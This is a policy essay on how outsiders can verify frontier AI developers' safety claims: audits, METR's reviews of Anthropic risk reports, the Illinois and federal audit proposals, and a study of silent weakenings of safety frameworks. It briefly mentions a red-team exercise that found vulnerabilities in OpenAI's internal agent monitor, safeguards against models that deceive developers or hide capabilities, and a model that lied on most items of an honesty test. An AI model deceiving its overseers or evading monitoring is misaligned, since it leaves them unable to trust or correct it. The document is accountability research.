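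Anyone with the time can read a disclosure closely, and doing so can reveal real faults. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in its August 2026 report but keeps its conclusions unchanged. But close reading would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters before the company disclosed it.

An outsider who re-runs a company's test may get a different result without learning why. Suppose a system card reports that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public benchmark. An outsider sends the model 500 of those prompts, chosen at random, and it refuses 90%. The margin of error is only about 3 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The company might have exaggerated, but it might also have updated the model since the original test or graded the answers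 differently. Public access is even less useful for measuring dangerous abilities, because filters may block the questions.

Privileged access avoids some of these problems. METR (2026) describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A reader learns much more from this than from a system card's statement that the company monitors its agents. If the two had found nothing, though, the exercise would have shown only that they couldn't beat the system in three weeks.

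Brundage and colleagues say that developers typically grant outside assessors access through private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If a company can block publication, readers may see only the assessments that went well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which four developers gave METR privileged access but had no right to approve the industry-wide report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR calls the change a meaningful improvement but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

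The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety issues that developers then fixed before launch. Such fixes make a model safer, but the tests help outside readers judge the developer only if somebody publishes the findings. Testing a model also can't show whether the company secures its weights or follows its own framework.

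Only an audit lets outsiders look systematically for things the developer didn't mention. Suppose a developer says its filter covers all 20 ways of reaching a model, but one of them has no filter. An auditor who inspects five of the 20 at random has a 25% chance of finding the gap, and one who inspects all 20 will find it. If the developer forgot the unfiltered route and left it off the list, the auditor would need a record that wasn't compiled for the audit, such as network logs. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were such a route.

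Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of a decision and truly independent verification. If nobody wrote down why a company released a model, an auditor a year later has to rely on what executives say they remember.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews show what an outsider can learn from a developer's full argument. For one review, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by secretly undermining the company's work, along with other materials. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated February 11 and then a revised version it received on March 3, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers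 the revised version, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would improve some parts. Readers of the public version couldn't have judged this for themselves because they couldn't see what Anthropic had removed.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's February argument on automated research. After seeing additional non-public material, METR found too little support for the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR did not necessarily think the risk was high, since a weak argument can still have a true conclusion. But under the strictest position, Anthropic would get no credit for saying the risk was very low.

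METR said it would publish a further review if any changes in Anthropic's revised public report materially affected METR's opinions. This precaution is sensible because a company could otherwise obtain a favourable review of one version and publish another.

A review of this kind starts from the developer's case. Anthropic chose which dangers to discuss, and METR judged the argument it received. A reviewer may notice that a danger is missing, but building an independent case about the model's risks would take much more work.

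Reviews are also slow and often partial. METR published its sabotage reviews 29 days after the date of the original report. Its reviews of two sections of the August report, on misalignment and automated research, came out on October 20 and November 5. Neither covered biological weapons, so someone who heard only that METR had "reviewed the risk report" could easily give Anthropic too much credit. Under the strictest position, the August report would have received no credit for roughly two months, while people were deciding whether to rely on the models it covered.

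### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits that go well beyond these reviews. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole organisation, including its hardware and decision-making, because a test showing that a model behaves harmlessly is weak evidence that it is safe from theft.

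Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish audits by how much they take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they verify more claims directly and examine more of the company.

| Level | What it offers | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
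| AAL-1 | A starting point for frontier AI generally | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of company-wide risk | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than AAL-2 | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet |

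An auditor's access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It could include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems might also summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

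AAL-4 is hard to achieve because a dishonest company controls much of what auditors see. It could give them a tamer model than the one it uses internally, or logs with the worst entries missing. To rule this out, auditors would need a way to prove that the model they tested was the one running in the company's data centres. Nobody can currently offer this level of assurance for a frontier developer, so a rule that required it would give none of them credit.

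Raters can practically refuse credit for unchecked claims only if they accept checks that leave some doubt and state how much. For example, raters could report that a claim passed an AAL-1 audit and list what the auditor took on trust. Points for promises would depend on what an auditor can inspect today, such as whether the company has funded the work.

Outside reviewers' findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions stop holding. They also propose combining periodic deep reviews with extra checks after major changes and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

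### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party for an annual audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. A developer that doesn't get the audit faces the Act's civil penalties, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

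The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the developer may impose its own security and confidentiality rules. The developer can, for instance, restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These precautions are reasonable for secrets that could help someone make a weapon, but they could also make a complicated problem harder to investigate.

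In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

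The same part of the Act contains the duty to report test results and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the auditor therefore has to consider both whether the developer followed its framework and whether it reported its results properly. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat any test. Auditors will probably also have to deal with rules that change during the period they audit, since one audit could cover several versions of a framework revised as often as Anthropic's.

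The public sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. This might help a later investigation, but officials who read the redacted copy when it comes out could miss a serious problem.

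### Licensed verifiers

A proposal in Congress would add a second kind of check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they later split up the draft and put its rules on catastrophic risk into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

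The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had complied with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

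To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the IVO could see unredacted materials and records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model.

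The bill gives IVOs a reason to report bad news. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. But proof that an IVO was too lenient might take years to appear, or come only after a disaster. Meanwhile, developers would choose which IVO to hire, so a strict one could lose business to a more lenient one. To limit this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and requires Congress's audit office to report annually on whether IVOs are still independent.

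The bill's future is uncertain. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on November 19 would keep state laws that offer more protection, but that no bill text had appeared by November 26. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will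 have to be reintroduced.

### An industry standards body

The largest developers now support outside checks too, at least in principle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates brokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea in July and suggested that industry provide most of the funding.

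李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarises what was known in late September about plans for the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't agreed whether it should also test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources for all the testing frontier models need. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

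The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the group, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

SAFA could create common standards faster than Congress, but the companies being examined would pay for the body that writes the rules and approves the examiners. The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although it isn't clear that everyone on the list had been approached. Her expertise would be valuable, but the same small group could end up advising the standards body and reviewing its founders. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming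 a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

### Subjective judgments and weak frameworks

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objects that auditors would make highly subjective judgments. This is a fair criticism of some parts of an audit. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a company ran a promised test before release, but they could easily disagree about whether its testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. DLA Piper notes that Illinois doesn't define the "internal controls" that auditors must assess. IVOs have to make an even broader judgment under the FRONTIER Act, where safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers might disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a small chance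 of a mass-casualty attack.

But if nobody audits the company, its own staff make the same judgments, and they have more at stake. Developers can reduce the subjectivity by writing clearer frameworks. An auditor has to interpret "appropriate testing", but can check whether the company gave five outside experts two weeks with the model. Where judgment is unavoidable, the auditor could explain it separately from the factual findings, so that readers can disagree with the judgment without dismissing the findings.

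The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, raises the opposite problem, that an audit against a weak framework certifies little. If the developer in the invented biology case loosened its definition of "meaningful help", an auditor could truthfully certify that the developer had followed its framework, even if the model was dangerous. The certificate might lead readers to trust the company more, which could make safety-washing easier.

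Accounting offers a way to deal with both objections. American companies prepare their own accounts, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules, and a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created the oversight board in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accountants still have to judge matters such as whether customers will pay their debts, but shared rules narrow the range of defensible answers.

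Parts of the AI industry already use outside standards. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the British Standards Institution now assesses how companies manage the risks of particular AI products, using a framework from the US standards agency NIST and an international standard. The scheme shows that companies can be certified against rules they didn't write, though it isn't designed for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

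The FRONTIER Act would apply the same principle to frontier developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says that IVOs would judge whether a framework was adequate, while auditors would check whether the company had followed it. This would address the Midas Project's objection better than the Illinois law does, because a developer couldn't pass both checks just by following a weak framework. Illinois could get much of the same benefit by adding minimum standards to its audit, if someone other than the developers wrote them.

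## How specific published commitments are, and how they change

An auditor can catch a company breaking a promise only if the promise is specific enough to break and the auditor knows which version applied at the time. Many commitments in current safety frameworks are vague, and developers often loosen them without clearly telling readers.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and reasons.

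All the companies scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best score earned on each criterion would score 54% overall.

| Area | All best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing decisions | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

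The 54% figure is good evidence against developers' claim that firmer commitments are premature, because at least one company has already made each of the commitments behind it. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without any scientific breakthrough. For example, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. However, the benchmark is demanding, since even a company that made all of these commitments would lose nearly half the marks. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

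The wording of the commitments matters more than the total scores for deciding how much credit they deserve, because vague commitments are almost impossible to break. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

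The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a well-written framework could score better than a careful one that publishes little. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. The scores are out of date for at least half the companies, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have since revised their frameworks.

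### Tracing 710 commitments

Those revisions would matter less if developers explained them properly. To find out whether they do, Zhu collected every version that the same twelve developers had published, except three that couldn't be retrieved. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, looking for each commitment from the older text in the newer one and noting any new commitments. The resulting list has 710 commitments, each of which the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added.

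Zhu called a change material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording that altered none of these didn't count. Under this definition, changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, disclosed each change. Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu coded that weakening as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could become half as frequent, so Zhu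 coded this as partially announced. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and Zhu coded this change as silent because none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. It has a strict version, which counts partial announcements as silent, and a lenient version, which doesn't:

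Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The 392 changes come from the eight revisions for which Zhu could compare the text with a company's account. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so there is no rate for them. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as unannounced, the strict rate would rise to about 71%. Zhu also excluded five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Including them would lower the rate, but probably not by much, because the one Zhu traced contained only five material changes.

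The strict rate is the better guide for readers who see only the announcement, and the lenient rate for those willing to compare the two texts. Both rates depend on how finely one divides the document. When Zhu grouped changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Which way commitments move

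Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are included. Neither percentage measures whether a framework has become better or worse overall, because a new promise can be trivial and an old one important. But if a company changes a commitment that a reader relies on today, it is much more likely to loosen it than to tighten it.

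Companies were also less open about changes that weakened their commitments. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, although some of them had only two or four strengthenings.

The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% against 30%. Companies omitted weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but they more often mentioned the general subject of a weakening without saying that the commitment had become weaker. This looks more like flattering description than concealment, though Zhu draws no conclusion about motives. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have built.

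### How reliable the coding is

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding under rules Zhu had written. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Codes from three fresh runs of the same model differed from these codes on 249 rows, so Zhu reviewed those rows again and had new copies of the model code them without access to the earlier answers.

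These checks cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure seems fairly stable, while the lenient one depends heavily on how a coder separates a vague mention from no mention. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Every coder except Zhu was a version of Claude, so the models could share mistakes that agreement between them wouldn't reveal.

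The sample is also small, and nobody has measured the same rate elsewhere, such as in banks' risk policies, so we cannot tell whether 64% is unusually high. But Zhu released the texts and every coding decision, so a sceptical reader could recode a sample in an afternoon.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The largest set of changes in the study came when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. By the strict measure, 58 of the changes were silent, compared with 27 by the lenient measure.

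In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company kept its existing safeguards, and most of what it loosened concerned future models.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | What the announcement told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training of any model as capable as one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place | Delay in certain situations that depend on competitors | Commitments the company makes alone would become "more realistic" |
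| Stolen models | Delete a model's weights if no interim measure can protect them adequately | No such promise | Nothing specific |
| Emerging dangers | Keep a list of other abilities that may need stronger safeguards, at that time cyberattacks | No such promise | Nothing |
| Security audits | Plan independent tests and audits of security | Less specific wording in a separate compliance document | Nothing about the move |
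| When to reassess risk | After a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or six months of other improvements | A risk report every three to six months | The new schedule, but not the end of the old trigger |

In the announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it was changing its approach, but it didn't use the word "pause". GovAI quotes Karnofsky as saying that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from an implied promise to pause. Karnofsky wrote that in a personal post, which Zhu doesn't count as the company's account. Anthropic is more direct in the introduction to the new policy. It acknowledges there that it had committed to keeping its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did, and that it can't commit to following, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the industry.

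Zhu counts Anthropic's removal of two promises, to pause and to delete weights, as announced, because Anthropic had explained that it was loosening commitments of that general kind. This is generous, since a customer who read only the announcement would not learn that Anthropic had ever promised to delete a model it couldn't protect. Zhu had first coded the removal of the deletion promise as only partially announced, which shows that the coding rules leave a lot of room for judgment.

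In its own comparison, GovAI noticed another unexplained change. The old policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and listed cyberattacks as a danger under assessment, while the new one mentions none of them. GovAI suggests Anthropic may have decided that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That could be a sensible decision, but readers had to guess whether Anthropic had made it.

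In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The log's entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, one describing it as a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement. On a literal reading, that entry doesn't keep the promise. Version 3.0 contains a very similar promise.

The promise to pause had been shrinking since before version 3.0. According to Zhu, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The October 2024 version instead promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. By version 2.2, the explicit promise to pause training applied only where a model needed better security. Comparing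 only versions 2.2 and 3.0 would therefore understate how much the policy had changed.

Version 3.0 did add some commitments. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it will delay its own highly capable models until it can do the same. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Keeping the first promise requires a lot of information about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often have to use its judgment.

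### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Changing a few words can also make a threshold harder to test. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the threshold for speeding up AI research if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x)", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Under version 3.0, published in September 2025, a model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially from "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions of such thresholds.

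The missing "2x" has attracted the most attention, but it was only an example, and the new baseline may matter more. Suppose AI progress in some future year runs at twice the average pace of 2020 to 2024, but only 1.3 times the pace of the year before. The company would have struggled to deny that this was a substantial acceleration under the old wording, but the new wording would let it use the previous year's pace as its historical rate and say the threshold was still some way off.

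The company also dropped the words "can or", which weakens a threshold meant to give early warning. A model that could greatly accelerate research, but that nobody had yet used that way, would have met the old definition but not the new one.

xAI went further in June 2026. Its previous framework accepted a model for release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Half is a very lax limit, but anyone with access to the model could check it. The replacement says that xAI will decide whether each risk is acceptable with "a margin of security", and gives no number in its place.

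Version numbers don't reliably show whether a framework has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a framework file without changing its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but Meta's replacement in March 2025 included two material changes. One of them excluded models that match but don't exceed the frontier from the framework's scope.

### Promises to the White House

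Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights and researching risks to society. To score the companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the original text didn't specify what would count as fulfilling them. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

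The sixteen companies scored about 54% on average, with OpenAI highest and Apple lowest. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, because the researchers used only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well and keep the details from potential thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had only about five months between signing and the end of the scoring period. But the low security scores do show that, more than a year after most companies had signed, the public had almost no basis for concluding that they had kept that commitment.

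Precise indicators can't fully make up for an imprecise promise. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, and two reasonable people could disagree about that after reading the same documents. Another is whether the company includes AI systems in its bug bounty, which almost anybody could answer. The study recommends that future commitments state the specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. It also suggests that companies report what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Such reports would make even a modest promise more valuable than most of those made in 2023.

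### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A company can satisfy California's duty to justify material changes, or the European code's duty to provide a changelog, with a general explanation that leaves out most of the individual changes. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after. There is no sign yet that the law helped, though eight revisions are too few to show that it had no effect.

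Longer explanations don't seem to solve the problem. Across the eight revisions, the rate fell as companies listed more separate items (a correlation of −0.58) but was only weakly related to how many words they wrote (−0.24). Eight cases can't establish much, but the result makes sense because a writer can skip an awkward detail more easily when explaining a theme than when filling in a list.

Anthropic's version 3.1 shows how redlines compare with written summaries. Anthropic described two updates to the policy that April as minor, said that neither significantly changed its substance, and mentioned smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five, but the company's written summaries didn't make two of them clear. Redlines take little effort to produce, and Anthropic deserves credit for being the only developer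 in the study to publish them. But it didn't publish one for version 3.0, the revision readers most needed help with.

Companies could obey the duty in form alone. Zhu raises the possibility of a redline that marks every edit without flagging the important ones. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a redline would mark nearly the whole document and help readers little more than having the two texts side by side. Zhu nevertheless says that a redline would automatically satisfy the duty, which conflicts with the requirement to state the direction of each change. Companies should publish a redline in addition to the list.

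A list of changes can also mislead. The company would decide which changes were material, and it could call a weakening a "clarification", combine several weakenings into one entry, or move a commitment to another document and say only that it had reorganised the text. The rule would therefore need to define "material", which California's law does not do, and to cover commitments moved to other documents. Zhu's six tests would be a reasonable starting point.

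Even so, a misleading list would be much easier to expose than a misleading test result, because anyone can compare two published versions of a framework without access to a model or permission from its developer. The EU's AI Office, which already receives signatories' full texts, could compare the versions itself and ask a company to correct its list.

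## Disputes over whether developers kept their commitments

It is harder to show that a company broke a promise than that it rewrote one, because an accuser has to establish what the promise meant, what the company did and sometimes what its private tests found. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the Midas Project's cases against xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gallagher writes for the group, so the claims are worth checking against the companies' own statements where possible. OpenAI's documents support much of the group's February 2026 accusation against the company, but only part of its September one.

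### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a full safety framework, in which the company promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own. That seems right, since a programmer who lets an agent change thousands of lines of code depends on its account of what it changed. In any case, xAI had published the framework only a week earlier and could have written in an exception for coding models. Gallagher mentions no such exception.

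xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit at 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", probably a slip for dishonesty.) A score that close to the limit is weak evidence that the model meets it. On a test of 1,000 questions the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the model's true rate could be above 50%. xAI would have needed a score of about 47% or lower to rule that out with the usual 95% confidence.

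California's law was not yet in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, so the company couldn't face a penalty under it for the release. xAI's written limit didn't stop the coding model's release, but it let outsiders identify the conflict from a single score. xAI dropped the limit in June 2026.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguards

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra safeguards for a model that reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), some of these address misalignment in large-scale internal deployment and are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI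 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous".

Near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that readers could take its framework to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, however little autonomy the model had. OpenAI said it had meant the requirement to depend on autonomy as well, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but not in real time. It admitted that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough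 to support a formal report on safeguards for internal risks.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its monitoring met the disputed standard. Its defence depends on its reading of the framework and on its claim that the model lacks autonomy. That claim is weakly supported because OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for autonomy and relies on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

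OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. That didn't prove the model had reached High capability, but OpenAI treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, OpenAI took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

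OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track during long tasks would struggle to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results of the proxy tests. The Midas Project answers that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. That makes it harder to assume that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, although even the best available model could fall short of a dangerous level of autonomy.

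Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argues that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is a good point whichever reading is correct, because a company can tailor an explanation to fit a release that has already happened, just as it can choose a threshold to fit a test result it has already seen.

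California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards. The written commitment didn't stop the release, but it probably prompted OpenAI to explain itself and so reveal how limited its monitoring was.

### Google's Deep Think update

Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

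The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model, which would mean users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

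The timing is only circumstantial evidence. A model can do better on puzzles by using more computing power on each one, and the fairest comparison would have been with the previous version of Deep Think. But Google's first answer doesn't settle the matter either, because under the wording Gallagher quotes, a large enough gain in performance calls for evaluations even if the underlying model is unchanged.

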